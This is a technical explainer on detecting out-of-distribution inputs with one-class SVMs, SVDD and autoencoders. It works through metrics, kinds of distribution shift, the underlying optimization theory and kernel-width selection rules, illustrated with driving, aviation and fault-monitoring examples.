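# One-class SVMs and autoencoder reconstruction error as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and why they miss subtle shifts

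## The task of flagging unfamiliar inputs from normal data alone

Novelty detection is the task of recognizing unfamiliar inputs when only ordinary examples, called normal data, are available for training. A novelty detector learns from the normal data and then scores how unfamiliar each new input is. An input from a different distribution than the normal data is out-of-distribution (OOD). Much the same problem is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or one-class classification, and Khan and Madden's *One-Class Classification* (2013) traces the idea of learning from a single labeled class back to 1975. Two of the most used detectors are the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) and the autoencoder. Both usually detect inputs that look nothing like the normal data, but they tend to miss subtle shifts, which are changes that leave inputs close to the normal data or overlapping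 with it.

Suppose a car steers by camera, its perception software learned from street scenes in clear weather, and it then drives into fog. The software still produces an output for every frame. A monitor running beside it could compare each frame with the training scenes and warn the driver when they no longer match. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tests such monitors. They learn from the Cityscapes training set, the same street scenes used to train the perception system, and must then distinguish new Cityscapes images from those in Foggy Cityscapes, a version with simulated fog.

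Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone, has a similar task in detecting conditions that reduce visibility, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it does so adequately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the system either did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA has not found a defect so far, and it does not say what kind of detector Tesla uses. Its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, which shows that conditions unfamiliar to a system may still be common on the road.

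Collecting foggy scenes and training on them too may well work for fog, but it doesn't help with smoke, a cracked lens or a mattress on the road, and no one could list every such input. Khan and Madden give the example of an operator who wants to monitor a machine for faults. Measurements of normal running are easy to get, but most possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them could be expensive or endanger staff. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that some events are too infrequent for anyone to have recorded them. They also warn that a detector trained on a few known kinds of OOD input may do well on those and poorly on new ones.

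An ordinary classifier can place its boundary between two classes because it has data from both, though Khan and Madden note that one trained only on fruit and vegetables will label a cat as one or the other. A novelty detector has only normal data, which does not determine how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction or which features of the input should count. The designer has to make assumptions about both, and an assumption that helps detect one kind of novelty can hide another.

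### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input an anomaly score. In this report, a higher score means a less familiar input, although some software uses the opposite sign. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it, which is the rule in the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag.

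The made-up scores below for 20 normal inputs and 5 OOD inputs are enough to compute all the usual measures. Each cell gives the number of inputs with the score at the top of its column.

| Anomaly score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OOD inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the threshold at 5, the detector flags three of the 20 normal inputs, a false alarm rate of 15%. It misses one of the five OOD inputs, which scored 3, so the miss rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 cuts the false alarm rate to 5% but doubles the miss rate to 40%.

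Any threshold trades one error against the other, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The table's 5 OOD inputs and 20 normal inputs form 100 such pairs. The OOD input at 3 outscores 11 normal inputs, the one at 5 outscores 17, and the remaining three outscore all 20, for a total of 88 pairs and an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

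FPR95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. In the table that threshold is 7, where the detector accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs and two of the five OOD ones, so FPR95 is 40%. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which confuses people because "positive" here means accepted as normal, so FPR95 is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

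The detector has an AUROC of 0.88 but misses two in five OOD inputs at a tolerable false alarm rate. Both measures also depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester chose. Replacing the inputs at 3 and 5 with two more at 9 raises AUROC to 1 and lowers FPR95 to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed. Good published results on OOD inputs far from the normal data are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on inputs near it.

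Outside the laboratory the problem is harder, because the second row of the table, the results for OOD inputs, is missing. Khan and Madden note that normal data are enough to estimate how many normal inputs a detector will reject, but not how many OOD inputs it will accept. So users tend to set the threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate. For a camera monitor that judges ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour, which puts users under strong pressure to raise the threshold. The effect on the miss rate is unknown until someone collects OOD inputs to test with. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements to state both rates as numbers, where a developer might otherwise promise only "a robust OOD detector".

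### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the normal data in two ways. In a covariate shift, familiar content appears under changed conditions, such as an ordinary street in fog or darkness. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines both shifts in terms of an input x and its correct label y. It defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution P(x) that leaves P(y | x), the relation of labels to inputs, unchanged, and a semantic shift as a change in P(y | x), whether or not P(x) also changes.

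No method that uses only inputs can detect a change in what the labels mean if the distribution of the inputs stays exactly the same.

Covariate shifts have causes other than weather. Hodge and colleagues list a camera that blurs, a sensor mounting that wears and begins to vibrate, a car built for American roads and exported to Britain, and a software module that reports Celsius to a system that uses Fahrenheit. A blurred road sign may call for different handling from a kind of sign absent from the training data, but a single anomaly score does not distinguish the two.

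Semantic and covariate shifts can both be near to or far from the training data. Tamang and colleagues describe a model trained on cats and dogs that is given an image of a fox, which is new content but looks a lot like a dog. A semantic shift could also introduce an object that resembles nothing in the training set. Covariate shifts range from a thin haze to fog that hides the road. Some covariate shifts develop gradually. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse with the slow growth of plants around an agricultural robot. Far shifts of either kind are easier to detect than near, or subtle, ones.

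Nobody has a principled way to decide where normal inputs end and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs begin. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, in steps. A network's accuracy on them fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The images could be called OOD from the first step or only from the last. Counting held-out test images as normal, as is usual, is also a choice. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that even those images almost never lie between the training images in the geometric sense, so strictly speaking only the training data are indisputably normal.

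### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

People who install a monitor on a perception system usually want to know when the system is wrong, but a novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs. A network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. At the first step of brightening, Guérin and colleagues' network still classified four in five images correctly, so rejecting them all would have discarded mostly correct answers. Their network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

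To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector from the known labels of which test images were normal. They tested it on 27 OOD datasets, with two network designs for each. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on normal images. It missed a larger share under covariate shift. These percentages depend on the mix of normal and OOD images in the test. In a deployment where nearly every input is normal, normal inputs would presumably account for a larger share of the errors.

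A newer aviation experiment shows the same gap with a real monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They paired it with a simple novelty detector that measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and rejects any image with an extreme value. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network erred on 20%. The detector rejected 19% of the images, and the network erred on about 21% of those, so rejecting images at random would have worked nearly as well.

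Then they corrupted the images. In the heaviest fog, the network got 29% of them wrong, while the detector rejected about 95%, including most of those the network got right. Medium frosted-glass blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, yet the detector rejected 19% of the images, the same share as with no blur. The blur barely changed the four properties that the detector measured.

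Some researchers conclude that the field should stop trying to detect unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts that standard: a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. One way to pursue this is to monitor the network's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that an input can look valid at the pixel level and produce a confident output even when the internal features the network needs are absent.

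The argument is sound for perception systems but incomplete, and Dario and colleagues' results also show why input monitors are still useful. Under heavy noise, the network erred on 82% of images. A second monitor, which examined the network's internal features, caught errors on only 5%, while the simple input detector rejected every image. A monitor that depends on the network can fail along with it. Some applications also have no prediction to check. An engineer watching a chemical plant's temperatures and pressures wants to know when the plant has changed, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself the goal.

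### Where novelty detectors work, and the two main kinds

Much of the recent research is on driving and aviation, but the methods are used well beyond them. Hodge and colleagues' survey covers road vehicles, medical and factory robots, aircraft and ships. In one maritime system it describes, a simulated copy of an autonomous vessel predicts the vessel's next state, and an autoencoder checks whether that state is OOD before the vessel reaches it. Machine monitoring is an older use. Khan and Madden report that David Tax tested a close relative of the one-class SVM on machine fault data in 2001. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) also mentions intrusion and fraud detection.

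Their own application is robot planning. A planner proposes sequences of movements, and a learned model predicts the states each would lead to. The planner then penalizes sequences whose predicted states an autoencoder reconstructs badly, on the assumption that the model's predictions are unreliable there. In a simulated cloth-handling task, this cut the average distance between the final and desired arrangements from 9.23 to 5.37, with smaller gains for rope and loose grains. However, the averages cover only five scenes per task, and the penalty weight was chosen separately for each task. At one of the weights, the result with grains got worse. The method can also raise false alarms, steering the robot away from unseen states that may be harmless.

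A one-class SVM compares inputs using a similarity measure called a kernel and fits a boundary around most of the normal data. A new input's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far it is from the boundary.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs the input from the compressed version. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score.

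## How a one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data

A one-class SVM looks for a small region of input space that holds most of the normal data. The method comes from *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, published first as a Microsoft Research report (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) and then in a journal (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001). Finding such a region is easier than estimating a full probability density, which would also show how common each kind of input is. The team's conference paper, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000), justifies choosing the easier problem by citing a principle of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of support vector methods: never solve a more general problem than the one at hand.

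### Similarity as a dot product

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs and the kernel width c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, an input has similarity 1 to itself, 0.37 to an input at distance 1, 0.018 to one at distance 2, and nearly 0 to any input beyond distance 3.

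A kernel is also a dot product, the number you get by multiplying the matching coordinates of two vectors and adding the results. For every valid kernel there is a map Φ that turns each input into a vector in a feature space, with k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y). For example, when x and y are single numbers, the kernel (xy + 1)² expands to x²y² + 2xy + 1, which is the dot product of (x², √2x, 1) and (y², √2y, 1). Evaluating this kernel therefore compares vectors in three dimensions without writing them down. The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so its vectors can't be written out in full, but an algorithm that needs only their dot products can evaluate k instead.

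A one-class SVM separates most of the normal data from the origin of feature space with a flat boundary called a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a plane. It places the hyperplane as far from the origin as possible. With the ordinary dot product as kernel, this boundary does not enclose the data. A detector trained on the numbers 1 and 2, for example, would accept every number from 1 upwards.

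Schölkopf and colleagues use two properties of the Gaussian kernel to show that it makes any data set separable from the origin. Because k(x, x) = 1, every input maps to a vector of length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere around the origin. The kernel is also always positive, so any two of the vectors are less than 90° apart. The training data therefore sit together on one part of the sphere, and a hyperplane can slice that part off as a cap.

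An input far from all the training data has a similarity near zero to every training point. Its vector is almost at right angles to all of theirs, which puts it outside the cap. This is true in every direction, so the accepted region in input space is bounded, though it can be curved or come in several pieces. Training favors the hyperplane farthest from the origin because moving the hyperplane outward shrinks the cap.

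Vapnik and his collaborators had separated data from the origin in this way in the 1960s. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest two reasons the idea then went unused for more than three decades: it allowed only linear rules in input space, and it had no way to exclude outliers.

### The optimization problem

For n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the one-class SVM solves this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

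subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The hyperplane consists of the points whose dot product with w equals ρ. The vector w is perpendicular to it, and its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖, so a small ‖w‖ and a large ρ both push it outwards. The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far training input i's dot product with w falls below ρ, and it is zero for inputs on the accepted side. Without slack, the region would have to stretch to include even a single anomalous reading in the training data. Slack lets the optimizer leave that reading outside, with a penalty of 1/(νn) per unit of slack, where ν is a setting between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

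Software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which gives each training input a weight αᵢ:

minimize ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The map Φ has dropped out and only kernel values remain. To make the sum small, the optimizer puts weight on inputs that are unlike the others, which tend to be those at the edge of the data. Platt and colleagues adjust the weights two at a time, since the weights must keep adding up to 1. The solution gives w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), and the detector accepts a new input x when

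Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ ≥ 0.

The sum is a weighted average of the new input's similarity to the training inputs. Training inputs with a positive weight are called support vectors. The others have zero weight, so the detector can discard them after training. A support vector whose weight is below the cap of 1/(νn) lies on the boundary, so its weighted average equals ρ. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009) points out that the optimization therefore supplies the threshold, and the user doesn't have to guess it. The anomaly score is ρ minus the weighted average, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above zero.

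At ν = 1 the cap is 1/n, so every training input must have weight 1/n. The sum is then the average similarity to the training set. This is the Parzen window method, an old way to estimate a density by placing a bump on every data point and adding the bumps. For lower ν, only the support vectors contribute bumps.

The smallest useful example has two training inputs, the numbers 0 and 1, with c = 1 and any ν below 1. Their similarity is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. By symmetry each gets a weight of ½, and both lie on the boundary, so ρ = ½(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.684. The results for new inputs are as follows.

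| New input | Similarity to 0 | Similarity to 1 | Weighted similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.779 | accepted |
| 1.2 | 0.237 | 0.961 | 0.599 | flagged |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.009 | flagged |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | flagged |

The accepted region is the interval from 0 to 1. On the sphere, the two training vectors are 68° apart and w points midway between them, so the cap extends 34° from w. The vector for 0.5 is 20° from w, inside the cap, and the vector for 1.2 is 44° away, outside it.

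The anomaly scores of 3 and 5 are almost the same, because no score can exceed ρ. Once an input is unlike anything in the training data, moving it further away barely changes its score. The midpoint is more troubling, because 0.5 gets a lower anomaly score than 0 or 1, the only two values in the training data. If 0 and 1 were the two normal positions of a valve and 0.5 meant that the valve had jammed halfway, the detector would score the jam as the most normal reading possible. A small enough c would open a gap between the two positions, but it would also tighten the boundary around each of them.

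### What ν guarantees

Schölkopf and colleagues state the direct meaning of the setting ν in a three-part proposition. In it, an outlier is a training input that falls outside the boundary.

- The fraction of outliers is at most ν.
- The fraction of support vectors is at least ν.
- As the training set grows, both fractions converge to ν with probability 1.

The first two parts follow from the constraints of the dual. With 100 training inputs and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/(0.05 × 100) = 0.2. Every outlier has this maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so there are at most five outliers. There must also be at least five support vectors, because fewer could not bring the total up to 1. The proposition assumes that ρ isn't zero, which a Gaussian kernel ensures because all its similarities are positive.

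The third part, unlike the first two, requires further conditions. The training inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, and no single value may have a positive probability. The kernel must be analytic (a smoothness condition) and not constant, and the Gaussian kernel is both. Real data can easily break the conditions on the inputs. A sensor that rounds to whole degrees returns the same few values repeatedly, and readings taken a second apart are hardly independent.

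The two fractions can differ widely in small samples. Schölkopf and colleagues ran the method on two sets of points in a square, and the second set had some extra points in one corner.

| Data | ν | c | Outliers | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 54% |
| Second set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 59% |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| Second set | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38% | 65% |

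In each row ν lies between the two fractions, as it must. At ν = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the extra points had almost no influence on the boundary, because the cap on the weights limits the effect of any one input. At ν = 0.1 the cap is five times higher, and the extra points affected the boundary. In a related result from the same paper, small movements of an outlier along the direction of w leave the hyperplane unchanged. That protects the detector from a few bad readings among its normal data, but it will also ignore a few good readings from a rare kind of normal operation.

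### The same boundary as a ball

A second method, support vector data description (SVDD), fits a ball around the normal data and leads to the same detector. In *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999), Tax and Duin looked for the smallest ball that contains most of the normal data. They developed the method further in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004). For a ball with centre a and radius R, SVDD minimizes R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. The constant C sets the penalty for inputs left outside the ball, as 1/(νn) does in the one-class SVM.

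Normal data rarely form a ball in input space, so this method also uses a kernel to work in feature space. Tax and Duin found that a polynomial kernel, such as the (xy + 1)² above, stretches the distances between inputs and produces large, mostly empty regions. They recommend the Gaussian kernel.

The dual of SVDD maximizes Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the weights again between 0 and C and adding up to 1. For a Gaussian kernel k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first term is 1 whatever the weights. What remains is to minimize the second term, which is the one-class SVM's problem with C = 1/(νn). The weights are therefore the same, and the centre of the ball is the vector w. The squared distance from a new input to the centre is

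1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and only the middle term depends on x. An input is inside the ball exactly when its weighted similarity is at least ρ. In the two-number example the squared radius is 0.316. The midpoint has a squared distance of 0.126 and is inside, while 1.2 has 0.486 and is outside.

The one-class SVM and SVDD can give different results with a kernel for which k(x, x) varies. Khan and Madden report that in practice the two methods perform comparably and both do best with a Gaussian kernel. They also report that when some normal inputs are much rarer than others, SVDD starts to reject the rare ones. The one-class SVM has the same weakness when the two methods are equivalent.

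C is less convenient to set than ν. Chang, Lee and Lin show in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that for C below 1/n the best radius is zero, so the detector flags every input that isn't exactly at the centre. The usual derivation of the dual overlooks this case, and users of their SVDD software had run into it. Raising C above 1 has no effect because the ball already contains every training input. The useful range of C, from 1/n to 1, corresponds to ν from 1 down to 1/n.

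### The postal-digit test

Platt and colleagues tested the detector on handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. They trained it on zeros only, then gave it new zeros and the other nine digits. With ν at 50%, it accepted 44% of the new zeros and none of the other digits. With ν at 5%, it accepted 91% of the new zeros and 7% of the other digits.

Their paper calls that 7% "false positives", in the same sense of "positive" as in FPR95, so the 7% are novelties that the detector missed. Its false alarms are the new zeros that it rejected:

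| ν | False alarm rate (new zeros flagged) | Miss rate (other digits accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0% |
| 5% | 9% | 7% |

At the lower setting, the result is respectable for a detector trained only on zeros. The 7% is an average over the nine other digits, and the misses were presumably not spread evenly, since a carelessly written 6 can look much more like a 0 than a 1 does.

In both rows the false alarm rate is higher than ν. The guarantee covers only the training inputs, which the boundary was fitted to, and the detector rejects new inputs from the same source somewhat more often. Tax and Duin estimate the rate for new inputs without collecting any, by leaving out one training input at a time and refitting the boundary. If the omitted input wasn't a support vector, the boundary doesn't change and the detector still accepts it. If it was, the region can shrink and exclude it.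 The fraction of support vectors is therefore an estimate of the false alarm rate, and by the second part of the proposition it is never below ν. In the two-number example the estimate is 100%, which is right because a detector trained on 0 alone accepts only 0.

The conference paper describes another experiment on the postal digits, this time to find bad examples within a data set. Schölkopf and colleagues trained on the collection's test images, which were reputed to include illegible and mislabelled digits, and looked at the 20 that scored as most anomalous. Most were oddly written or had the wrong label. To detect the wrong labels, they had to append each image's label to its pixels as ten extra numbers, because a neatly written 3 labelled as an 8 can't be distinguished from normal data by its pixels alone.

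### What the error bound covers

Schölkopf and colleagues also prove a bound on errors for new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They enlarge the region slightly by setting the threshold some margin below ρ, and bound the probability that a new input falls outside it. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training set. It falls as the number of training inputs grows, and rises with the total slack and with the flexibility of the functions that the kernel allows. A wider margin tightens the bound but enlarges the region. The researchers' only practical advice is to use a threshold below ρ on new data. For the zeros, this would have reduced the 9% of false alarms, but the 7% of misses would have stayed the same or risen.

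So the theorem limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. A detector that accepted every input would satisfy it. The theorem doesn't specify a distribution of OOD inputs, so the probability that one falls inside the region is undefined.

To estimate the miss rate anyway, Tax and Duin later assumed where outliers would lie. According to Khan and Madden, they scattered artificial outliers evenly through a ball around the normal data and counted how many the detector accepted, which measures the volume of the region it treats as normal. This was feasible for up to 30 dimensions, but even a tiny CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Evenly scattered points also represent subtle shifts poorly.

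Khan and Madden report Campbell and Bennett's criticism that the origin in a one-class SVM acts as a prior assumption about where abnormal inputs lie. They call this the problem of origin. With a Gaussian kernel, no input lands on the origin, but the inputs on its side of the hyperplane are those with little similarity to any support vector. So the assumption is in effect that OOD inputs do not resemble any of the normal ones.

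The preference for a hyperplane far from the origin keeps the region small in feature space. Vert and Vert (2006) note in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* that the 2001 article left open whether the region is also as small as possible in input space, and they prove that it can be, in the limit. If the kernel width shrinks at a suitable rate as the training set grows, the function the one-class SVM learns converges to the density of the normal data, scaled and cut off above a ceiling. A threshold below the ceiling then recovers the region where the density exceeds a chosen level, and no smaller region holds the same share of the normal data. The convergence rate they could derive is slower than 1/√n and gets worse with every added dimension.

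A detector that reached this limit would draw its boundary around the smallest region, which is the best choice if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere. But an incipient fault, one so early that it barely affects the measurements, produces readings close to the usual ones, and the detector would still accept every faulty reading that fell inside the boundary.

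## How kernel width and the outlier fraction set a one-class SVM's sensitivity

Training a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel requires choosing two numbers, the outlier fraction ν and the kernel width c. The outlier fraction caps the share of training inputs that fall outside the boundary. The kernel width comes with no such guarantee, but it has more influence on which shifts the detector can catch.

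### Very small and very large widths

As c shrinks towards zero, the similarity of any two different inputs falls to zero, while each input keeps a similarity of 1 to itself. The training objective, ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), becomes ½ Σᵢ αᵢ². Because the weights add up to 1, this is smallest when they all equal 1/n. Every training input is then a support vector on the boundary, and ρ is 1/n. A new input that isn't a near-exact copy of a training input has a weighted similarity close to zero, so the detector flags it, however ordinary it is. Checking the guarantee on ν doesn't expose this problem, because the guarantee still holds with no outliers and 100% support vectors.

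As c grows, every similarity approaches 1, and the first terms of the exponential series give k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/c. Let m be the weighted mean of the training inputs, Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, and V their weighted squared spread around it, Σᵢ αᵢ‖xᵢ − m‖². The weighted similarity of a new input x is then

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≈ 1 − (‖x − m‖² + V)/c.

V is the same for every new input x, so the score depends only on the distance from x to m, and the boundary is a sphere around m. The same approximation reduces training to maximizing V, which is SVDD's problem without a kernel. A very wide kernel therefore gives a ball around the data in input space, and ν controls how many training inputs lie outside it.

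Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) varied the kernel width on 267 points arranged in a banana shape in *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*. They express the width as s, where c = 2s², so that it is in the same units as the data. At s = 0.1, every point was a support vector. Between 0.4 and 1.1, the boundary followed the banana, and the number of support vectors fell from 86 to 30. Beyond s = 5, only three support vectors were left, which is enough to determine a circle.

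### What a sphere hides

Suppose two measurements are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. A circle that holds about 95% of the readings needs a radius near 20, because the first measurement varies so widely. A value of 5 on the second measurement is five standard deviations from the mean, which happens by chance less than once in a million readings. But if the first measurement is near zero, that reading is only about 5 units from the centre of the circle, so the detector accepts it. If every reading shifts by 5 on the second measurement, the share flagged rises only from 4.6% to 5.3%.

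A smaller kernel width c would let the boundary follow the narrow axis. However, the same width applies to the wide axis, where the training inputs are much further apart, so the accepted region breaks into disconnected pieces unless there are many training inputs.

Dividing each measurement by its spread solves the problem in this case. Both spreads become 1, the radius shrinks to about 2.4, and the reading at 5 is well outside it. Rescaling has the same effect as giving each measurement its own kernel width. However, it also makes a measurement that varies only through sensor noise count as much as any other.

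Rescaling also fails when the narrow direction is diagonal. Two thermometers in one tank rise and fall together, so their average varies a lot and their difference varies little. If the spreads are 10 along the shared direction and 1 across it, each thermometer has a spread of 7.1. Dividing both readings by 7.1 leaves spreads of 1.4 and 0.14, which is still a ratio of ten to one, so the detector can still miss a drift in one thermometer. To equalize the two directions, the user has to rotate the data onto its principal axes before rescaling.

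### The jammed valve at smaller widths

In the earlier example, a detector trained on the valve positions 0 and 1 with c = 1 accepted a valve jammed at 0.5. Smaller widths give these results:

| c | Readings accepted | Jam at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | accepted |
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.09 and 0.91 to 1 | flagged |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.0001 and 0.9999 to 1 | flagged |

At c = 0.1, the jammed valve has a similarity of e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.082 to each position, far below ρ ≈ 0.50002. The gap in the middle opens once c falls below about 0.41. But at c = 0.1 the detector also flags a reading of 0.01, whose weighted similarity is 0.4995, so almost any sensor noise would set off the alarm. At the same width, a detector trained on a few hundred readings scattered around each position would accept the ordinary scatter and still reject the jam. The smallest useful c depends on how densely the training data cover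 the normal range.

### Why cross-validation doesn't find the width

People usually choose an ordinary classifier's settings by cross-validation. They train on part of the data, count errors on the rest, and keep the setting with the fewest errors. With only normal data, the only errors they can count are false alarms, and a detector that accepts everything has none. Cross-validation would therefore favor wide kernels, however many abnormal inputs they miss. Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017) say in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* that standard methods can't be used directly because the abnormal class is missing.

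Schölkopf and colleagues left open how to choose the kernel width. When they searched the postal digits for bad examples, they used a value common in two-class classifiers for those images, c = 0.5 × 256, where 256 is the number of pixels in each image.

### Rules that use only the training data

Several later rules come from researchers at the statistics software company SAS Institute. For the peak criterion, Kakde and colleagues solve the SVDD problem at many values of s and record the optimal value of the objective, which is the ball's squared radius plus the penalty for points outside. This value falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as s grows, because the feature vectors move closer together. The rule picks the first s at which the curve's second derivative reaches zero, where the curve is falling fastest. In practice, they estimate the second derivative from differences between neighboring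 values of s, smooth it with a spline, and accept any s where the 95% confidence interval includes zero. For the banana, this gave values between 0.5 and 0.85, all with good boundaries. The rule has no theoretical basis and came from noticing, in plots of two-dimensional data, that good boundaries tended to occur at such values of s.

The peak criterion is slow, since it needs a solution for every s on the grid. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, derive a formula from the small-width limit instead. When s is tiny, the table K of similarities between training inputs is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They require K to differ from I by at least a fraction δ of the size of I, measuring size by the square root of the sum of squared entries. If D² is the mean squared distance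 between pairs of training inputs, the average of the squared off-diagonal similarities is at least exp(−D²/s²), by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The requirement therefore holds whenever (n − 1) exp(−D²/s²) ≥ δ², and the mean criterion uses the smallest such s:

s = √(D² / ln((n − 1)/δ²)).

D² follows from the variances of the variables, so computing it takes only one pass through the data. The median criterion uses the median squared distance instead of the mean. Both criteria still need a value for δ, and the researchers chose √2 × 10⁻⁶ because it worked in most of their tests. With 1,000 training inputs, this value makes s about a sixth of the typical distance between two inputs.

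*A New Bandwidth Selection Criterion for Using SVDD to Analyze Hyperspectral Data* (Liao, Kakde and colleagues, 2018) removes the free choice of δ. Its modified mean criterion sets δ equal to the cube of 1/√ln((n − 1)/δ²). Since δ appears on both sides, the method starts from δ = 1 and recomputes until the value settles, usually after three or four rounds. For 1,000 inputs, δ comes to about 0.017, and s is 1.5 times as large as under the original rule. This formula, too, was chosen because it worked in experiments.

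Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018), in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, again look for the steepest point of a curve, but their curve takes much less computation. They first cluster the training data and use the cluster centres, usually five, as landmarks. For a given s, they measure how much of each training input's feature vector a combination of the landmarks' vectors can reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the results. The average is near 0 for a tiny s, when nothing resembles the landmarks, and near 1 for a huge s, when everything does. The trace criterion picks the s at which this average rises fastest. They have run it on data sets with two million observations.

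### How the rules compare

The trace paper tests six rules, including three older ones. The coefficient of variation rule maximizes the ratio of the similarities' variance to their mean. The farthest-neighbor rule maximizes the average difference between an input's similarity to its nearest neighbor and its similarity to its farthest. The edge-detection rule finds training points at the edge of the data, creates artificial outliers just beyond them, and uses those outliers for cross-validation.

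Two of the test sets, Shuttle and Tennessee Eastman, have labels. Shuttle has 58,000 observations, each with nine measurements from a shuttle. About 80% of them belong to one class, which the researchers treated as normal. The Tennessee Eastman data come from a simulated chemical plant with 41 variables and 20 faults. The researchers scored each rule by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted inputs that are normal and the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts.

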